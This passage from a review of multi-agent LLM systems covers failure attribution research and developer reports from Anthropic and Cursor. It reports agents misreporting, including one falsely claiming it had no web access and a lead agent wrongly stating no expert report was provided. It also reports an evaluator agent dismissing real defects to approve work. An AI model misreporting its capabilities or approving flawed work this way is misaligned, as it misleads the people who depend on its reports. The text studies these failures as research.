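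The agents in these systems shared one task and usually one owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had private files. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers built the scenarios, so the runs are not records of commercial use, but they show how recent models behave.

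No agent in the traces went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its usual browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When an agent makes a false report like this, the others tend to accept it and stop trying. Lead agents also submitted final documents before their peers had replied. In one antitrust case, the lead wrote that nobody had provided an expert report, although another agent had the report and the lead had never asked for it.

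Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the system itself has to run checks because agents won't check unprompted. A coordinator could do this, but only if its instructions or software make it open the source. Asking it only to combine the reports would leave the false claim in place.

### Finding the agent at fault

A developer repairing a failed team, or a coordinator penalizing an agent for a failure, needs to know which agent caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test of this called Who&When. Three experts read failed runs and named the agent responsible and the decisive step, then settled uncertain cases together. A model taking the test must identify the same agent and step.

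People often disagree about which agent and step caused a failure. Before any discussion, experts in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) let annotators mark any steps they thought had contributed to a failure, and all three annotators agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one had marked. Models also struggle to identify the step. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method found the right step much less often than the right agent.

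*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asks the agents that did the work to judge what went wrong, whereas most methods give the whole record to one judge. Each agent reviews its own behaviour and what it saw of the others, then votes privately on which components were at fault. A program adds up the votes, giving slightly more weight to an agent's vote against itself. In a trading system with 15 components that could be at fault, a vote against oneself counts 0.75 and a vote against one other component counts about 0.68.

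The researchers also tried letting agents read everyone's reviews before voting, both with and without the chance to question one another. The table gives the percentage of correct attributions after deliberate faults in the 12-agent trading system and in a simulated children's rehabilitation clinic.

| System and model | Single judge | Vote after own review | Vote after reading all reviews | Vote after questioning peers |
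|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 85 | 36 | 67 |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 67 | 54 | 50 |
| Clinic, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 63 | 58 | 42 |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 120B | 32 | 47 | 45 | 29 |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 20B | 13 | 31 | 32 | 19 |

Independent votes beat the single judge in every row, and sharing reviews did the most damage in the trading system. One of its data feeds contained a harmless oddity, financial results dated in the future, which most reviews mentioned. After reading the reviews, agents added the analyst who used that feed to their suspects, and the analyst received as many votes as the real culprit. With DeepSeek, the share of unanimous votes rose from 0% to 55% while accuracy fell by 49 percentage points. A coordinator that consults several agents should therefore collect their opinions before letting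 them discuss the case.

The comparison favored voting over the single judge. The vote count always named as many components as were actually faulty, so an agent could accuse two innocent components along with the culprit without spoiling the result. The single judge had to decide how many components to name, and its list counted as wrong unless it matched exactly. Voting also used many more model calls. A fairer test would query the single judge several times, combine its answers in the same way and tell it how many culprits to name.

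On 121 failures from Who&When that nobody had planted, independent votes were right in 48% to 55% of cases and the single judge in 31% to 41%. Even the better method was wrong about half the time, so it is too unreliable for deciding rewards or charges.

### What developers report

Developers of coordinator-based products can describe conditions that no benchmark reproduces, such as users with vague requests and runs that last for hours. But they choose which runs to publish, they usually change several parts of a system at once, and their companies sell the models or tools they describe. Their reports of failures are therefore more convincing than their reports of gains.

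Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search, starts several sub-agents in parallel and combines their findings. A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own test of research tasks. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many.

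That extra computation may explain much of the gain. When Anthropic analysed results on the web-search test BrowseComp, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. The company did not report a comparison with a single agent on the same budget, or with a group of peer agents. Kim and colleagues' finance results suggest that much of the benefit would remain if the agents only searched in parallel.

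The lead agent checks its sub-agents mainly by judging whether their findings are sufficient. If the findings leave a gap, it can change its plan or start more sub-agents. A separate agent then matches the claims in the final report to their sources. The lead agent waits for every sub-agent in a group to finish and cannot redirect any of them while they run.

Early versions of Anthropic's system delegated badly, and some started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. When the lead agent requested research on the semiconductor shortage without dividing up the work, one sub-agent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then added rules to the lead agent's prompt that assign one agent to a simple factual question, two to four to a comparison, and more than ten, with clearly separate duties, to complex research. Human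 testers also found that the agents chose pages designed to rank well in search engines over better sources, a fault the automated tests had missed.

In March 2026, Anthropic described a different team for building software. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through the finished program as a customer would. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed on tests before each stage, including 27 for a level editor. The work failed if it fell below the minimum on any of several criteria.

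The developer asked both this team and a single agent to build a program for making video games. The team cost more than 20 times as much. Its game was playable despite some faults, while the characters in the single agent's game did not respond to the controls. This large difference comes from only one request and one run of each system, and the single agent had a far smaller budget.

At first, the evaluator found real defects but then found reasons to dismiss them and approved the work. The developer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions over several rounds until its grading was reasonable. Two differences may explain why this seems to contradict Wahi's experience with rewriting a rubric. This evaluator could try out the program, and its developer judged the improvement personally, while Wahi counted matches with reference scores. Even after the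 changes, the evaluator missed bugs in less visible parts of the program.

When Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.6, the developer removed the separate stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks that the new model could handle well alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users could not move clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record.

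Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a much larger team at the coding company Cursor, with hundreds of agents working on one project at the same time. They produced over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Cursor first tried a flat structure, but coordination took up too much of the agents' effort. It then divided the work between planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them without talking to one another. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh.

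ZenML reports that the new structure solved most of the coordination problems. This is a rare account of one developer trying both peer coordination and a hierarchy on very large projects, and it favours the hierarchy. It provides much less support for a central evaluator, because Cursor introduced the judge along with planning, separate roles and regular restarts, and the judge decided whether to continue, not which worker's answer to use.
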